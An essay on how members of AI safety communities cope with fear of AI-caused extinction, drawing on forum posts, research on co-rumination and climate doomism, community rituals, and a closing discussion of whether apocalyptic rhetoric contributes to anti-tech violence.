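People who are frightened about AI can feel worse whether they keep it to themselves or talk about it. Those who keep quiet may conclude that nobody else is afraid, while those who talk about it every evening with equally frightened friends may feel understood and still sleep badly. Members of AI safety communities have publicly described both experiences, and psychologists have studied a similar trade-off in young people's friendships since 2002.

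### Breaking the silence

One parent wrote on the EA Forum that effective altruists who see a real chance of extinction within a decade or two usually discuss probabilities and interventions, and say less about how they feel. The parent thought nobody wanted to sound crazy by feeling too much or callous by feeling too little, and suspected that people so keen to do right by the world would worry about having the wrong emotions. The parent was also afraid of upsetting people. They had not thought of this silence about feelings as harmful until somebody pointed out how unnatural it could feel to come to terms with something so enormous alone.

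The parent described how friends had reacted. One had a couple of months of low mood and depression when AI progressed faster than they expected. Another compared his situation to crossing a very high glass bridge, where he mostly looks ahead and feels normal but sometimes looks down and gets vertigo. A friend with short timelines and a high p(doom) keeps calm by deliberately thinking "we will win". The parent had cried over the forecast "AI 2027" and could hardly bear the thought that their son might not grow up. Someone who has seen only one of these reactions may take it for the norm, much as the researchers in AE Studio's survey misjudged what their colleagues expected. Reading a list like this can correct the mistake.

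Talking also gave the parent an argument they found surprisingly reassuring. A friend pointed out that AI would on average lengthen the boy's life, because it could extend it so much if things went well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he would live to 85 without advanced AI, and that with it he has a 30 per cent chance of dying at 10 and a 70 per cent chance of living to 150. His life expectancy would then rise to 108 (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 150). He would still have a 30 per cent chance of dying at 10, so the comfort depends on whether a parent focuses on the average or on that risk.

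The parent had also heard from people who felt isolated. Some lived among friends and relatives who didn't take the danger seriously. Others sympathised with both the worried and the unworried, and felt that everyone else had a tribe. Open discussion at a hub may help the first group a lot, but it could make the second group feel more left out.

### A newcomer with nothing to do

A content writer wrote on the EA Forum that she started reading about AI because she was afraid ChatGPT would take her job. She soon came across Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, looked for a less bleak view, and found Yudkowsky's, which was bleaker. She thought at first that she had found a doomsday cult. She then spent a month looking for an article saying that most experts expected a milder outcome. She found surveys and forecasting contests in which the estimated chance of extinction was mostly in single digits, but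 also well-known researchers who were nearly certain of it, and she compared this to getting diagnoses "from about 30 different doctors".

By then she was spending every free second looking up other people's timelines and p(doom). She couldn't talk to her friends or family, who thought the idea was ridiculous and had seen her get worked up over other worst-case scenarios. She doubted that her school maths would solve the alignment problem. The thought that everyone might die soon also made it hard to save money, look after her mental health or find a job she liked. She asked the forum's readers how they coped.

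One reader with a master's degree in machine learning told her that the field explained itself badly and that she could help, as a writer, by publishing her understanding as it developed. Other replies did not address her question and instead argued about whether extinction by AI was "plausible" in the same sense as extinction by supervolcano, and whether the two probabilities were the same kind of thing.

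She had followed the same forecasts, podcasts and threads as people at a hub, but without their dinners, colleagues and job offers, and she had nobody to talk to until she posted. Her case is therefore stronger evidence against publishing frightening forecasts without advice than against frightened people talking to each other.

### People who felt better

A LessWrong commenter read Yudkowsky's essay "AGI Ruin" at 21 and spent nearly a year burned out, crying at night as they imagined superintelligence taking away everyone they loved. At 24 they were calm and working on AI safety research, and they wrote their comment for "any person who is in the same place I was". They still took the risk seriously, but they had come to see fear as a stage that people pass through, and to believe that human kindness would live on in whatever AI systems learned from us. Their account shows that someone can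 recover without leaving the field, though the cause of the recovery is unclear because in those three years they had grown older, found rewarding work and changed their mind about what extinction would mean.

Another LessWrong user, who was having nightmares about dying within five years, asked for tips on not going insane. A longtime PauseAI volunteer replied that normal mental health advice still applies and that action is the antidote to anxiety. The volunteer had once broken down sobbing in the shower, convinced that the world was going to end and that they weren't doing enough, and then started a local group in Phoenix. They began by handing out flyers, which they thought would be hard to do badly even with social anxiety. They expected people to humiliate them, but almost everyone was nice. After meeting the volunteer once, a state representative drafted a bill on AI transparency.

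This volunteer still thinks it more likely than not that everyone will die soon, so taking action seems to have changed how they felt without changing their forecast. They still feel some distress, writing that they are now "anxious when I take action and depressed when I don't", though the anxiety is about things like preparing presentations. A second PauseAI participant had disconnected emotionally from AI risk three years earlier, which helped. Their anxiety returned more vividly when they got involved again, and they then found relief in meeting calm, determined people at a PauseAI conference and in inviting friends home to talk about the subject.

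One reply in that thread offered comfort that was unsound for some readers. It suggested keeping in mind that, for at least the next five years, each of us is more likely to die of something other than AI. That is true for an old person with moderate fears. But a healthy 25-year-old has roughly a 1 per cent chance or less of dying from other causes in that time, so if they put the chance of extinction from AI at 5 per cent, AI is the more likely cause of death by their own estimate.

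Someone who works in psychiatry said doctors have a rude private name for the condition of patients whose lives would make anybody miserable. This person had once treated someone for anxiety about the Singularity (the point at which AI progress runs beyond human control). They couldn't do anything about the AI, and thought the treatment had helped mostly because talking helps. They advised a user with nightmares to try not to think about it, put the effort into something productive or enjoyable, and see a doctor if the distress became unbearable.

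People whom the talk had harmed most may have left the forum, so these comments can't show how common recovery is.

### What psychologists mean by co-rumination

In 2002 the psychologist Amanda Rose proposed the term co-rumination for the way some friends keep discussing the same problems, speculating about them and dwelling on how bad they feel. Researchers had already found that friends become closer by confiding in each other, and that people who dwell on bad feelings tend to become more distressed. Rose thought that some conversations had both effects. She surveyed 608 American pupils in four grades, from about age 8 to 15. Those who co-ruminated more had closer and better friendships, but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Girls co-ruminated more than boys.

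A single round of questionnaires can't show which came first. Later research followed pupils over time and found that among girls, co-rumination predicted both a rise in symptoms and better friendships, and the better friendships then led to more co-rumination. Among boys it predicted only better friendships. If the girls' pattern held at an AI safety hub, people would keep having upsetting conversations because those conversations made them feel close, and their friendships would look supportive to outsiders.

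Co-rumination is weakly correlated with depression. *The Relationship Between Co-rumination and Depressive Symptoms* (Dong, Qi and Zhao, 2025) combined 66 studies of 27,794 children, adolescents and young adults and found a correlation of 0.128, which accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in symptoms. The correlation was weaker in adolescents than in undergraduates and adults, so studies of schoolchildren may understate it for the adults who work on AI. Another meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.15 with mental health problems, which fell to 0.08 after controlling for how much people ruminated alone. Some of the apparent harm may therefore arise because gloomy people have more gloomy conversations. The correlation with relationship quality was much larger, at 0.42.

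Two recent studies are more favourable to co-rumination. *More benefits than costs* (2025) surveyed 510 Dutch adolescents four times. Those who generally co-ruminated more were also more depressed, as in earlier studies. But when adolescents co-ruminated more than usual for them, they reported better friendships and no more depression. The first result could arise even if co-rumination does no harm, because some people may be both persistently sad and inclined to talk about it. Still, four surveys could easily have missed an effect that lasted only a few days.

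*It takes two to co-ruminate* (2025) studied 85 pairs of college friends, mostly white women, who discussed one friend's problem for eight minutes. Both friends then watched the recording and rated how much they had been dwelling on the problem during each 30-second segment. When both kept dwelling on it, they found each other more responsive and considered the problem closer to being solved. When only the person with the problem kept dwelling on it, there were fewer benefits.

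Eight minutes of talk may actually help with a quarrel between flatmates. If two friends talk about extinction and come away feeling that the problem is closer to being solved, they probably just feel better about it. That relief may be worth having, but it could also make them less inclined to act.

The older study *Co-rumination mediates contagion of internalizing symptoms within youths' friendships* followed 274 pairs of friends over six months, during which one friend's depression tended to spread to the other. Among the adolescents, co-rumination (repeatedly going over problems together) helped explain the spread, and ordinary confiding did not. This suggests that telling a friend you are terrified of AI is different from going over the terror with them every week. The parent who wrote on the EA Forum was doing the first, since they gave readers permission to think about something else.

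### Talking about a shared threat

Most of these studies concern private troubles, such as a falling-out or a bad mark, and in most of them the listener is safe from the problem. In AI safety, both speaker and listener believe they are in danger. The nearest comparison is Stone and Veksler's *Stop talking about it already!* (2022), which surveyed 345 adults, mainly in the United States, about Covid-19 between March and May 2020. It replaced "problems" with "coronavirus" in a standard co-rumination questionnaire, so people rated, for example, how far they and their friends would talk about coronavirus instead of anything else.

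| Measure | Correlation with co-ruminating about Covid-19 | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety at the time | 0.34 | 12% |
| Depressive symptoms | 0.32 | 10% |
| Anxiety about one's health | 0.25 | 6% |
| Loneliness | 0.19 | 4% |
| Feeling supported by others | −0.01 | None |

In Stone and Veksler's study, the links between co-rumination and both anxiety and depression were more than twice as strong as the average in the meta-analysis by Dong and colleagues, and they remained after the researchers allowed for age, money worries and other circumstances. Co-rumination usually has a social benefit, but people in this study who co-ruminated felt no better supported. They were also lonelier, although the link with loneliness disappeared once the researchers allowed for other factors.

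This is the best evidence for the view that doom talk does harm, but it is not strong. Fear may have led people to talk about the virus, rather than the other way round. Most of those surveyed were white women recruited through social media, and 92 per cent were keeping away from other people, which may be why talking brought them no closer. Rationalists who socialise in person are not isolated in this way. Stone and Veksler recommended limiting conversation about the virus to five or ten minutes and then moving on to something else, such as happy memories or plans, but they hadn't tested this. It would be odd advice for a team of alignment researchers, who have to discuss the danger all day, though it might suit them outside work.

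Whether people talk about doom at work or at dinner may matter a good deal. Co-rumination, by definition, doesn't move towards action or relief. Two researchers who spend an hour discussing how an AI system might deceive its operators, and finish with an experiment to run, have talked about doom without co-ruminating. The content writer had no such work, so she could only keep reading.

### Does fatalism stop people acting?

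The other charge against shared talk of doom is that it makes people give up. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI, but researchers have looked at it for climate change. *I have no future*, a commentary on climate doomism, argues that such despair undermines action, harms mental health and makes social change less likely. It sets out ways to counter doomism but doesn't measure the effects it attributes to despair.

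A very large experiment published in 2024, led by Madalina Vlasceanu and Kim Doell, tested 11 messages meant to strengthen people's belief in climate change, their support for climate policy and their willingness to act. Some of the researchers described the work in Resilience and reported in Scientific American that the gloomy message had no effect on beliefs or support for policy. It made people more willing to share information about the climate, but they put less effort into a task that paid for planting trees.

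If AI resembled climate change in this respect, gloomy posts would spread well and leave readers less inclined to do anything difficult, which is roughly what critics of these communities say. However, none of the 11 messages increased the effort people put into planting trees, and several reduced it, so the fall may have had little to do with despair. Some people may have been tired of the survey by then. Each person also received only one short message, which is a weak substitute for years of believing that everyone is going to die. The task was small and the participants came from the general public, whereas people in AI safety have often chosen their careers because of the danger.

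Another experiment, planned for spring 2026, addressed more directly whether fatalism is self-fulfilling. The researchers intended to give some participants a text presenting climate inaction as psychologically inevitable, others an account of successful campaigning, and the rest something unrelated. They would then compare the groups' fatalism, belief in collective action and intentions to act.

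AI safety communities often recommend action as a remedy, so the experience of people who do act is also relevant. *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people's collective environmental action* followed young climate activists and volunteers, who began more distressed about the climate than their peers. Six months later they felt more connected to others, more hopeful and generally better, but their distress about the climate had increased. In their journals and group discussions, they described setbacks, backlash and disappointment, along with community and purpose.

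The Phoenix volunteer's account is similar, except that their worry about the end of the world faded. Activism may make a person happier overall but more upset about its subject, so a survey that measured only one of these could mislead. *Climate change and mental health*, a 2025 review of research on distress about the environment, warns that action may fix people's attention even more firmly on the one issue, and that actions that conflict with a person's other values, such as confrontational protests, can lead to a spiral of despair. Perhaps PauseAI should advise shy newcomers to start with whatever they can do without hating it.

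The comparison with climate has other limits. Climate harm comes in degrees, so it is almost never too late to prevent some of it, and a climate doomer who denies this contradicts the science. Extinction either happens or doesn't, and no comparable body of measurements can show that somebody with a p(doom) of 95 per cent is wrong. For both groups, though, a small reduction in the danger may still be worth the effort. Yudkowsky's log odds were meant to make people feel this, with mixed results.

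Cognitive behavioural therapy often works by showing people that their fears are exaggerated. *A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress* raises the problem that climate scientists' catastrophic thoughts are accurate. With AI, a therapist can't assume that the fear is accurate or that it is exaggerated. The LessWrong thread's advice to treat the sleeplessness and nightmares directly, without trying to change the person's p(doom), avoids this dilemma.

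### Must one despair to belong?

Some people suspect that a community that constantly talks about doom will come to expect its members to feel hopeless. There is evidence for a milder version, in which people feel obliged to keep paying attention. *'Taking the green pill'* reports interviews with people in severe distress about the climate. They saw disengaging as ignorance and moral failure, so they kept following the news and acting on it even though it hurt. Some had given up flying or decided against having children, and one had been sterilised.

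The LessWrong user Ruby, who had argued against the word "doomer", adopted a similar rule in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025). Ruby avoids any approach that relies on not thinking about the danger, reasoning that a person who never thinks about doom is hardly better off than one who doesn't believe in it. Ruby calls someone who faces the danger a "Looker", and expects to think about doom a little too much and suffer for it. Ruby presents this as a personal choice, and thinks that people in general face the danger far too little.

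The parent on the EA Forum also sometimes thought that they ought to face the future, feelings and all, but feared they would break if they stared too hard at the prospect of their son's death. They concluded that our duties to the world are about "helping improve it, not feeling its sadness", and compared this to learning how bright the sun is by using instruments instead of looking at it. They found it useful to have people around who reminded them of this view, so belonging to the community helped them feel that they didn't have to dwell on the sadness.

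Readers have also welcomed optimism. In June 2022, soon after "AGI Ruin" appeared, Paul Christiano published a long list of points on which he agreed and disagreed with Yudkowsky. One reader thanked him for a message that "the community needs to hear right now". Another asked which message this was, and the answer was that Yudkowsky could be wrong and that the situation wasn't as hopeless as he thought. A third added that the community would do better with a more positive attitude even if all of Yudkowsky's predictions were correct. This warm response suggests that the community didn't demand hopelessness. But Christiano was already one of the field's most respected researchers, and a newcomer who doubted the danger might have been received less warmly.

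Hopelessness can also be attractive in itself. Ruby describes a temptation to raise one's p(doom) because certainty is easier to live with than doubt, and because bad news hurts less when you have no hope left. Ruby adds that expecting doom can make a person depressed and that depression makes every prediction gloomier, so the two can reinforce each other even without other people's influence. Ruby tries to resist this by keeping some uncertainty, and wonders whether the chance that things go well is 3 per cent or 5.

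### What the communities have tried

The best-known ritual is the Secular Solstice, which Raymond Arnold started in New York in the early 2010s. People gather in midwinter for songs and speeches, which become bleaker as the organisers put out the lights. After a period of near darkness, the lights return and the songs turn hopeful. Frightened people can face the prospect of doom together at an agreed time and then stop, which may not happen when the subject comes up at a party. Participants who see no grounds for hope may find the last part hollow, or may just enjoy the singing.

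Ruby's guide is for individuals. Ruby had written a shorter one after the events of April 2022, advising readers to be gentle with themselves, think for themselves and not act rashly. Ruby thought this advice was fine but didn't answer "the utterly crushing weight" of expecting to lose everyone. The longer guide compares the situation to loving someone who is terminally ill, except that everybody has the illness, including Ruby's infant daughter.

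The guide's main advice comes from acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to make room for painful feelings without fighting them. Ruby calls fighting them "Struggling" and thinks it makes them worse. People who let the dread sit alongside a good meal or an afternoon with their child often find that it recedes for a while. Accepting a feeling doesn't mean accepting the situation that caused it. Ruby permits changing a feeling by changing the world or correcting a mistaken belief, but not by adopting a belief because it is more pleasant. For people who can't think about anything else, Ruby suggests considering exposure and response prevention, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder in which patients face what frightens them without carrying out their usual rituals.

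A Substack writer called Sarah takes almost the opposite approach in "A defence of slowness at the end of the world". She describes living in both a Fast World, where AI will transform everything within a few years, and a Slow World, where there is always another Sunday for coffee in bed. She thinks people trying to reduce the risk should work in the Fast World but not live there. When a friend gets engaged, she wants to imagine decades of marriage, which she thinks is part of being happy for somebody. She also dislikes the pity that believers in short timelines can feel for people making ten-year plans, as if they were swimming against a tsunami they couldn't see.

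Sarah admits that this is a form of denial, and writes that she wants to delude herself as thoroughly as she can. Ruby would call that illegitimate. Their views may be closer than they sound, since Ruby doesn't try to think about doom all the time and Sarah still wants to remember it while she works. They disagree mainly about whether a person may deliberately put a true belief out of mind for the evening. A practical advantage of Sarah's approach is that people who follow it will keep up their friendships, and probably their savings, in case the world continues. It is harder for people with no work in the Fast World, because they have no set working hours to confine their fear to.

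Ruby published a companion piece collecting other people's approaches, and the clinical psychology student who replied to a frightened reader of Yudkowsky's post listed exercises and therapies. These lists save people in distress some searching and point them towards professional help, which friends can't replace.

Nobody appears to have measured whether any of this works. Readers have thanked the writers, but no one has published questionnaire results from before and after a Solstice, or compared people who followed Ruby's guide with people who didn't. Surveys of these communities are little help, since neither AE Studio's finding about timelines nor Rethink Priorities' figures on recruitment show whether respondents were in good spirits or whether their morale changed as they spent more time together.

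### Does apocalyptic language lead to violence?

A few critics think talk of doom can also harm people outside the community. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, reports that the suspect had a manifesto listing AI leaders to kill and had earlier told podcast reporters that AI would probably end the human race. She also cites the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader had been part of the rationalist community, though she stresses that the leader did not represent it.

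Abrams argues that people who expect the end of the world accept greater risks and may come to feel that ordinary ethics no longer apply. She draws parallels with Islamic State and with white supremacists who want to hasten society's collapse. She mostly blames the heads of AI companies, including Altman, for the talk of doom. She wants them to be open about the risks but avoid doomerism, and quotes Amodei's call for a sober, fact-based discussion.

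The movement immediately responded by condemning violence. Yudkowsky and Ladish had both argued years earlier that desperate acts would not save anyone. Condemnation is necessary, but it doesn't address the argument that the warnings themselves make some people desperate.

Apocalyptic belief is too common to be a good predictor of violence. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans thought they were living in the end times. That is about 100 million adults, almost none of whom have attacked anyone over it. Her cases are people who did turn violent, and she doesn't compare them with the much larger number who heard the same warnings and wrote to a politician, changed jobs or did nothing. Even a tiny effect would matter, though, because a single attacker can kill someone.

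Abrams's remedy is also hard to apply. She wants people to base the discussion on facts and not fear, but those who expect extinction think they are reporting the facts, and softening their estimates in public would mislead people about what they believe. They can more easily avoid telling listeners that only one desperate option remains, the danger Ladish's readers saw in playing to one's outs. They can also follow a warning with something lawful to do. The Phoenix volunteer felt better after handing out flyers, and a frightened and angry person may be safer in a group that hands out flyers than alone reading forecasts.
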